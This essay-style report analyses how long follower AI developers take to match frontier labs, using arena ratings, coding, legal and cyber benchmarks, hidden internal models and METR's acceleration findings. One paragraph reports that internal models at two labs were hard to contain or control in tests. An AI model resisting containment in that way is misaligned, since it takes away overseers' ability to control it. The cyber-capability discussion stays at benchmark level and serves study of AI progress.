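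Developers specialise only when they have a comparative advantage. Suppose two skills are equally weighted, and each developer has a different skill in which its investment produces four times as much ability as the other developer's. At the costs in the paper's example, each invests only in the skill where it has this advantage, winning two-thirds of the comparisons on that skill and losing two-thirds on the other. Neither would gain by changing its investments, so both leads last.

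Gaps close when returns diminish. A developer that has already spent a lot on a skill gets little from spending more, while one that trails may still have cheap improvements left. Under one set of conditions, a trailing developer closes at least a fraction *β* of its gap in each period:

*β* = *pμ* / (*M* + *pμ*)

The number *μ* measures how much a trailing developer still gains from investment, relative to the size of its gap. The number *p* is a lower limit on the reward for improving, measured in extra comparisons won, and *M* is an upper limit on how steeply the marginal cost of investing rises. If *pμ* equals *M*, at least half the gap closes each period.

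No term in the game stands for checkability, but it could naturally enter through developers' production functions or through noise in judgement. In maths, where the training algorithm is public and the verifier is easy to run, most developers probably get similar improvements from the same investment, so their production functions are similar. In law, the return depends on whose lawyers write the rubrics and whose customers send in corrections. This gives some developers a lasting comparative advantage, and the game then allows lasting leads. When judgement is noisy and graders can barely tell a good memo from a fair one, a small improvement wins few extra comparisons, so neither the leader nor a developer close behind has much reason to pay for it.

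The proof that gaps vanish completely also assumes that returns shrink towards zero for everyone, including the leader. This is a strong assumption for AI, because a new method makes further improvements easy for whoever finds it, and the gap opens again.

### What happened on a voting site

To see whether real developers behave this way, Raman and colleagues used LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They included the eight categories that had ratings for the whole period, such as coding, maths, creative writing and instruction following. They looked at 106 cases where one of 12 developers replaced its top model, and compared the improvement in each category with the developer's earlier gap to its best rival.

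On average, each 10 points of gap went with 4.8 points of extra improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and it was stronger in 2026 (8.5 points) than in 2025 (4.6). Some of this pattern could be due to chance, because a model that was unlucky in the votes looks further behind than it is, and its successor then appears to improve more. Correcting for this hardly changed the result.

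Taken literally, a slope of 0.48 means that a follower closes 48% of its gap with each release. If the leader did not improve, a 100-point gap would shrink to 52 points after one release and about 27 after two. If the leader gained 24 points between the follower's releases, the gap would settle at 24/0.48 = 50 points.

| Follower's releases so far | Gap if the leader stands still | Gap just before the next release if the leader gains 24 points each time |
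|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 52 | 76 |
| 2 | 27 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 57 |
| 4 | 7 | 54 |
| Many | 0 | 50 |

A leader that improved twice as fast would be ahead by 100 points instead of 50, but the lag in time would be the same, a little over two of the follower's release cycles. This may partly explain why lags in months have stayed fairly steady while the frontier has sped up.

But taking the slope literally overstates how much followers catch up. It compares a developer's improvement with its own usual improvement in that category and with what others managed in the same quarter, so it describes how developers repair their weak spots rather than how they catch up overall. An appendix separates the gap into the developer's own weakness and the rival's strength, and only the weakness predicted extra improvement. The estimate for the rival's strength was −0.08, with a standard error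 of 0.12. This counts somewhat against the idea that a visible target spurs followers to improve, because a leader's jump should then have drawn a bigger response. However, followers may take longer than one release to respond.

The field did get more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Part of this may be because voters find it harder to choose as more answers become good enough for what they asked.

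Some strengths and weaknesses lasted anyway. After removing each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, the researchers found that 29 of 104 developer-category differences kept the same sign in every quarter. If the signs were independent coin flips over ten quarters, fewer than one would be expected to do so. They aren't independent, however, because a developer's top model often stays the same for several quarters. The paper's examples are Anthropic's weakness in English and steady result in instruction following, and Cohere's strength in creative writing. None of these is in maths or coding, as one would expect if leads fade faster on skills that are easy to check, but three examples are weak evidence.

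The paper and its appendices break the catch-up slope down by year, by choice of rival and by how strong the developer's models were, but not by category, so the paper leaves the central claim untested. The dataset is public and would allow a rather good test. Users vote in every category, including maths, so the way of measuring stays the same while the ease of training differs. If checkability matters, the slope should be steeper for maths and coding than for creative writing.

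### Kimi K3 on coding and on law

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seemed to show a contrast between easy-to-check and hard-to-check skills that is missing from the voting data. The investment firm Gradient argued in *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026) that K3 had matched the frontier on coding and document extraction, where a program can verify the result, but still trailed on law, medicine and tax, where developers have to pay for expert judgement. Gradient relied mostly on tests by Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations with the same agent software for every model.

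The scores appear to strongly support the idea that leads fade faster on skills that are easy to check. On SWE-bench Verified, K3 fixed 93.4% of the bugs and the best model, Claude Opus 5, fixed 97.0%, a gap of 3.6 points. On legal research, K3 scored 44.2% and Opus 5 scored 55.3%, a gap of 11.1 points.

However, points near the top of a scale aren't worth the same as points in the middle. Measured in odds, Opus 5's advantage over K3 is 2.3 to 1 on the coding test and 1.6 to 1 on the legal one, so by that measure K3 was further behind in coding. Opus 5 came out eight days after K3, so neither gap measures how long K3 took to match an earlier model. Placing K3 between two earlier Claude models helps to estimate that lag. Anthropic released Fable 5 about five weeks before K3, and Opus 4.8 about a week before Fable 5. Most of these scores are from Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased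 Benchmarks*, and the ratings for GDPval, the test of office work, are from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Test | What decides the score | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | 88.6% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Vibe Code Bench (building web apps) | An automated tester that uses the app | 82.7% | about 84.9% | 90.4% |
| CorpFin v2 (questions on long credit agreements) | Answers found in the document | 66.7% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
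| Legal Research Bench | Lawyers' rubrics | 43.8% | 44.2% | 49.5% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Blind comparison of the work | 1600 | 1668 | 1760 |

K3 falls between the same two models on coding, document extraction, law and office work, with a lag of five to six weeks behind them on each. These estimates are uncertain. Vals AI has also published slightly higher scores for K3, 72.6% on CorpFin v2 and 46.2% on legal research, which would suggest a shorter lag. But a legal score of 44.2% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a lucky draw could hide a lag of nearly three months, back to GPT-5.5. The comparison also mixes checkability with secrecy, since SWE-bench Verified is public and the legal test is private. Even so, the best-known case for the claim shows no clear difference in lag between checkable and judged work.

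Gradient's most "diagnostic" evidence is a test of factual accuracy, on which K3 answered 70.1% of software engineering questions correctly but only 37.7% of those on law and 37.5% on health. Questions in all three fields have known answers and are easy to check, so the gap may have another cause. K3 may have been trained on less legal text than code, or the legal questions may be harder for every model. Gradient gives no breakdown by field for Fable 5 that would settle which explanation is right.

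K3 also did well on some work that is hard to check. AA-Briefcase is a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from thousands of input files, and are scored partly on the quality of their analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a rating of 1543, second only to Fable 5 at 1574. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 54% of comparisons with K3.

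### One release later

Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence for the claim. Vals AI found that between the two versions, Moonshot AI's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard command-line tasks that a program can mark, rose from 17.2% to 63.6%, which was within two points of the best model. Between the same versions, its score fell from 46.2% to 37.5% on legal research and from 33.4% to 24.9% on a private test of tax questions.

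In a few months, Moonshot AI almost eliminated its gap on a checkable skill but lost ground on two judged ones. On legal research, K3.1 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.5, which was already more than six months old when Moonshot released the new weights, although K3.1 Pro's overall lag that day was only 64 days. Customers could still use K3 for legal work.

This happens to leaders too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1% on the same legal test, and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, scored 28.9%. Vals AI notes that another recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, often declined to commit to a conclusion that the facts supported, which loses the points for required statements. A judged score can drop because the way a model answers changes, so lags on judged skills are erratic as well as hard to measure.

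Other open-weight models don't share K3.1 Pro's profile. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, ranked fourth of 37 on Vals AI's test of financial analysis and fifth of 35 on Harvey's legal tasks, but 41st of 61 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro ranked second of 82 on SWE-bench Verified, 11th on legal research, and 33rd of 52 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench uses unit tests to grade answers, and a program can grade Terminal-Bench too. So a follower can rank near the top on one easily checked coding test but far down on another, and rank higher on legal work than on that second test.

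The simplest explanation for these profiles is that models do best at the skills their developers train for. Moonshot AI has prioritized coding for some time, and in April Vals AI (2026) described coding as the strongest area of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.6. Developers may choose to train for coding partly because it is easy to check and partly because coding customers bring in money. If so, checkability affects the lag by influencing what developers choose to train for, and a follower that chooses differently, like Thinking Machines, gets a different pattern.

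### Gaps that open with each new kind of skill

SemiAnalysis argues that the size of a lead depends mainly on how new the skill is. In its account, a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up, until the next advance starts the cycle again.

In the era of early scaling, the tests were school maths problems, short programs and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 began 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's scale, and open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began that September with o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. SemiAnalysis finds that closing times have halved with each era, which would mean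 the first gap took about 17 months to close. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a similar delay in the first era, when an open model took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on a different test.

Ease of checking can't explain why closing times fell. A program could mark most of the tests in all three eras, and if anything the tests became harder to check. Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no time, while setting up a computer for an agent and testing what it has done takes minutes or longer. If ease of checking governed how fast leads fade, closing times should have stayed level or grown, so something else must have outweighed it. Possible causes are those that help with any skill, such as more experienced teams, more chips, and stronger models to copy. Developers also release models more often. The two leading labs together released one every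 51 days in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. If followers have sped up similarly, they spend less time waiting to show what they can do.

SemiAnalysis does offer one observation that supports the claim. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the firm's set of agent tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. If they are right, Anthropic still led only in what the tests couldn't measure.

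### One conjecture, two refutations

Few skills are easier to check than mathematics with a proof checker, and a result from October 2026 suggests that a lead there can be very short. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

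Anthropic's model therefore had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, so the algorithm didn't come from OpenAI's paper. Two companies with different models and staff reached the same famous result at almost the same time. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One would expect this if a perfect verifier lets everyone with enough ability and computing power reach the same result.

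The episode is still a weak test of the claim. Both companies were at the frontier, so it shows that two leaders were close together, but not how long a follower would take to catch up. People are also more likely to notice when two companies solve the same problem at once than when one solves it alone. Most importantly, there is no comparable case for a skill that is hard to check. If two labs arrived at the same piece of good legal judgement in the same week, nobody could certify that they had.

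### Checkable skills with long lags

If leads fade faster on skills that are easy to check, they should fade quickly in offensive cybersecurity, where a program can check whether an attempt in a test environment worked. But in October 2026 Epoch AI found open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks (*Open-weight models*), longer than the four-month overall lag it had measured in May.

The same page gives a lag of about 7 months for a very different skill, reasoning about IKEA furniture. Epoch AI showed models 60 photos from three furniture builds, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months. The answers should also be easy to mark, since each photo shows a definite state of the build. Developers are unlikely to set up a training programme for this skill, so the long lag fits the view that followers keep up on the skills they concentrate on and fall behind on others.

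Government testers have also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer exercises in simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the same model on a wider range of skills.

| Skill | Follower | Source | Lag |
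|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Open-weight models | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Cyber, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, long exercises | GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
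| Furniture assembly | Open-weight models | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The table doesn't show whether open-weight models lag more or less on cyber than overall. They lag more in Epoch AI's figures, but GLM-5.2 lagged less in CAISI's, which come from one model and one set of methods. Nearly every test behind CAISI's overall figure can also be marked by a program or an answer key. GLM-5.2 was practically level with the American models on three maths tests but scored 42% on the private PortBench, where Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%. Part of that contrast arises because the maths tests have become too easy to separate the models, but the remaining spread among these checkable skills is still wide.

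Kimi K3 was much further behind on cyber than on anything in the earlier table of its scores. On ExploitBench, a public 41-task test, it scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leaders' odds of success were therefore almost seven times K3's. In a simulated 32-step network exercise, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, according to the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). K3's ExploitBench score was also below the 40.7% that GPT-5.5, from April, got when CAISI ran the test for its study of GLM-5.2. The two runs aren't perfectly comparable, but K3 was probably at least three months behind on this test, compared with five or six weeks on coding and law.

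The size of this lead also depends on whether a test measures what a model can do or what it will do for a customer. The two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Vals AI leaves them on in its CyberBench and counts a refusal as a failure. For ordinary users, the open models may not lag at all. In Vals AI's results, the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Flash ranked first of nine models in September, and the small open-weight Inkling 2 Mini later tied with Claude Opus 5.5.

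### Why cyber might be different

The Decoder suggests that the cause is filtered training data. If Moonshot AI trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, it would have collected plenty of coding and office work but little offensive security, because Anthropic's safeguards block offensive security requests. K3 would then be strong on the tasks those safeguards allow. This explanation fits K3's scores well, and better than the others do, but it depends on an accusation that Moonshot AI disputes. It is also incomplete, because a follower with a verifier should be able to train without the leader's answers. If filtering did hold K3 back, then K3 depended on Claude's answers more than the theory predicts for a skill that is easy to check.

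Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, makes filtering look less decisive. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company says that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, that "every gain comes from post-training", and that its cyber capabilities are "emergent". If that's accurate, the model gained its cyber skill through training on code, and filtering answers didn't completely prevent this. GLM-5.3 became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, though it was still 6 to 7 months behind.

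Computing power must account for part of every lag. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying earlier in 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." A general shortage of chips should slow a follower about equally on most skills, so it can't by itself explain why K3 did worse on cyber than on coding. It could if practising cyber skills costs more. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its network exercise costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at list prices. A single group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for each question in training R1-Zero, would cost about $740. A developer would pay less than list price but still far more than for a maths problem, because the attempt itself is expensive even though checking the result costs almost nothing. The cost of attempts would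 also explain why GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost 7 on the long ones, although AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

On this view, Wei's list of properties includes how fast a solution can be checked but omits how hard it is to produce one. For long tasks, producing the solution is the slow and expensive part, so even a perfectly checkable skill can favour the developer with the most chips.

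The newness of the leading models' gains explains the gap at least as well. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. K3 appeared three months later, when, according to SemiAnalysis's cycle, the gap should be widest for any skill. AISI warns that the 4-to-7-month lag it reports doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps, because GLM-5.2 was catching up with earlier models.

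The effects of secrecy and newness are hard to separate here, because followers could neither study Mythos Preview's answers nor try the model. They did know that such a model was possible, which helps somewhat, and anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5.

My own ranking of these would be a guess, and the evidence hardly allows more than that.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of lags across skills.

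| Explanation | Where followers should lag most | What should shorten the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Work that only experts can judge | A cheap verifier for that work |
| Filtered data | Subjects that leaders' safeguards block, checkable or not | Training tasks of the follower's own |
| Secrecy | Skills of models that leaders hold back | A public release |
| Computing power | Nearly everything, long tasks most of all | More chips |
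| Newness | Whatever the frontier learned last | Time |

A tester could compare four skills that frontier models acquired within the same few months, so that all are equally new. Two are easy to check: long command-line tasks, which safeguards rarely block, and long cyber exercises, which they do block. The other two need judgement: tax research, which is not blocked, and deciding how serious a security flaw is for a particular company, where safeguards often intervene. The two skills that need judgement should show the longest lags if checkability determines the lag, while the two security skills should show the longest lags if safeguards determine it.

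The tests would have to be private, with safeguards off, and use tasks of about equal length so that differences in the cost of practice don't affect the results. The tester would fit a separate ability score for each skill and convert it to months, because points mislead, as K3's legal scores did. Including ByteDance would also help, because it has given up distillation and its models should not inherit the gaps that Claude's safeguards leave. Repeating the tests after six months and a year would show whether every lag shrinks as the skill ages.

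AISI and CAISI could run a smaller test of whether filtering is the main cause by giving Kimi K3.1 Pro the cyber tests that K3 took. That model almost caught up on command-line tasks within a single release. A similar gain on the cyber tests would be evidence against that explanation, and a score near K3's 32% would be evidence for it.

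## How to allow for models and methods that are not public

Outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use, so almost every published lag leaves out whatever the leader keeps inside the company. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician has a row marked "unreleased" and no score, so it couldn't affect the measured frontier however good it was.

Models that do go on sale may be months old by then. According to the same data, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but measuring its lead from the release date misses up to 117 days.

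Followers also hold models for a while before releasing them, so the correction has two parts:

lag between companies = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the closed model it matched. If the closed model had spent 60 days in internal use before its release, and Moonshot AI had held its own model for 20, the lag between the companies would be 64 + 60 − 20 = 104 days. If a leader gains four months on its rivals and also starts holding its models four months longer, the lag between releases doesn't change.

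### Stronger models inside the labs

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

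Some details about Anthropic's models are public because METR examined them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Nobody outside the company can match these codenames to later products, so one of these models may have gone on sale since.

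Counting internal models also changes how fast progress appears to be. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits the data once the internal models are included.

### AI research as a partly checkable skill

A hidden model matters most if it helps to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. Skill at carrying out experiments is much easier to check than judgement about goals, because a developer can measure how well a new model predicts text, or how fast a piece of training code runs, and get a number that is hard to dispute.

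The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows the limits of this checking. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that a 1% speed-up takes humans about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were noise.

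Two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Contributors can time a training run to check whether a change made it faster, but deciding which of many possible changes to try takes the kind of judgement that TasteVal tests.

A follower can measure training speed or prediction loss as easily as the leader can, but it can't easily get the leader's record of failed ideas, which took chips and months of work to produce. The lead in AI research may therefore consist mostly of knowledge that benchmarks don't measure, even where every experiment is easy to score.

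### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on hidden progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had access for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Zvi recounts that they saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and that they conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic judged the relevant information too sensitive to share even with them.

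METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

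The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

METR measured progress mainly on "well-specified tasks", which someone can score, so the doubling may not apply to skills such as legal strategy or choosing a research programme. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that in-house data from OpenAI and Google show much less ability on real work than benchmark trends imply. He reports that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's models could complete internally with 80% success grew far more slowly than popular extrapolations predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable detail, so his argument doesn't refute METR's finding about that company.

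METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

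Both reasons are plausible, and both protect Anthropic's lead. Rivals learned that a doubling was possible, which may encourage them to look for one, but they didn't learn which changes produced it. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves a good deal of weight because METR takes no payment from the companies for its work and disclosed its access and the redactions. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

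### What a doubling does to a six-month lag

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both companies used to progress at the same speed. Let one unit be the progress either company made in a month. If both continue at that speed, the follower will still be six units and six months behind a year later.

Now suppose the leader, which starts with no hidden models, doubles its internal progress to two units a month but lets its released models improve by only one. The follower continues at one unit a month and releases each improvement immediately.

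| Months since the doubling | Leader's internal level | Leader's released level | Follower's level | Lag between releases | Lag behind internal models | Time the follower needs to reach the internal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |

After a year, the public lag is still six months, but the leader is 18 units ahead internally instead of six. The backward-looking lag behind the internal models is nine months, because the leader reached level 12, where the follower is now, three months into the year. Even someone with full access to the leader's models would have seen no change in that lag for the first six months, because the follower was still passing through levels that the leader had reached before it sped up.

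If the leader released nothing, the follower would match the leader's best public model after six months, and the press would report that the gap had closed.

The outcome depends heavily on the follower's pace. If the follower also sped up, to 1.5 units a month, it would end the year at level 18. That would put it six months behind the internal models by the backward-looking measure, and it would need eight months to reach the leader's year-end level. Followers also use AI in their research and learn from released models, so assuming they keep a constant pace is probably too pessimistic. But a leader that withholds its best model leaves them less to copy.

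### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, offers a different view of hidden progress. It gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. For *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub>)

where *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI calls this number log-perplexity and measures it on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on the open maths problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean)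 probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of the model and its training data, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

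The factor of seven doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Anyone who had watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. The recent pace looks more dramatic because loss was unusually flat in the earlier period.

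Part of the flat stretch may also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate progress. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

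Prediction loss is about as checkable as a measure can be, but it can't currently be used to tell who leads, because developers use different test data and nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on its private code. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Several developers could solve most of this problem by letting an independent tester score their base models per character on the same secret text. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its figures shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but decided that shared safety measures mattered more.

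### Google DeepMind's slower figures

A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures behind this finding. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of changes that people handed entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

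Google DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests had grown by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data therefore don't rule out a modest acceleration. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing.

In late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had driven the recent leap in its models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he gave no details of the method and also credited investments and decisions from six or seven months earlier. He was speaking after the release of several newer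 models, and AI can help a great deal with individual tasks without measurably speeding up the whole process, so his statement contradicts the October figures less than it seems to. Those figures deserve more weight because they include a measured rate.

If Anthropic has doubled its pace while Google DeepMind has gained a third at most, Anthropic's lead should be growing. Yet Google's new models were competing at the top of public benchmarks by November. Google's larger spending may have made up the difference, or Anthropic may have been further ahead with models that nobody outside the company could test.

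### A result without a method

On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

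Cryptography suits this kind of disclosure because breaking a code is hard, while checking that someone has broken it can be easy. An official could encrypt a test message and ask for its contents without knowing how the attack works. Officials may have seen the full methods in this case, but the public can know that the capability exists without being able to copy it. A leader can therefore prove a lead on an easily checked skill and still keep secret the methods a rival would need.

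As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, secrecy at one leading company probably wouldn't have kept the other from reaching a similar result, though the two may not have found exactly the same weaknesses. Chinese developers now know that there are weaknesses to find, but not in which algorithms.

### What outsiders can infer

Scientific results are probably the most useful sign outsiders have of what an unreleased model can do, because an open problem can't be solved by memorising an answer. OpenAI's ten maths solutions in August revealed something about Astra before testers could use the public model. METR's *Notes* list an August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, maths and algorithms to look for an acceleration. Companies choose what to publish and when, and seldom list every failure, so a month with few results could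 mean either slow progress or a decision to withhold them.

Trends in public scores are easier to get but are weaker evidence about the present. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models on three measures. Several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. These scores also cover only what developers have released.

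Companies sometimes publish how much code their staff produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase makes each researcher more than twice as productive. His conclusion, which some of his colleagues dispute, depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, which also depends on chips.

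Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, while METR estimated that the company was progressing only twice as fast as before. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that a staff survey gave little evidence of the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

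Revenue is the least direct sign. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even if no company's own growth does. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

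### How large a lead permits a slowdown

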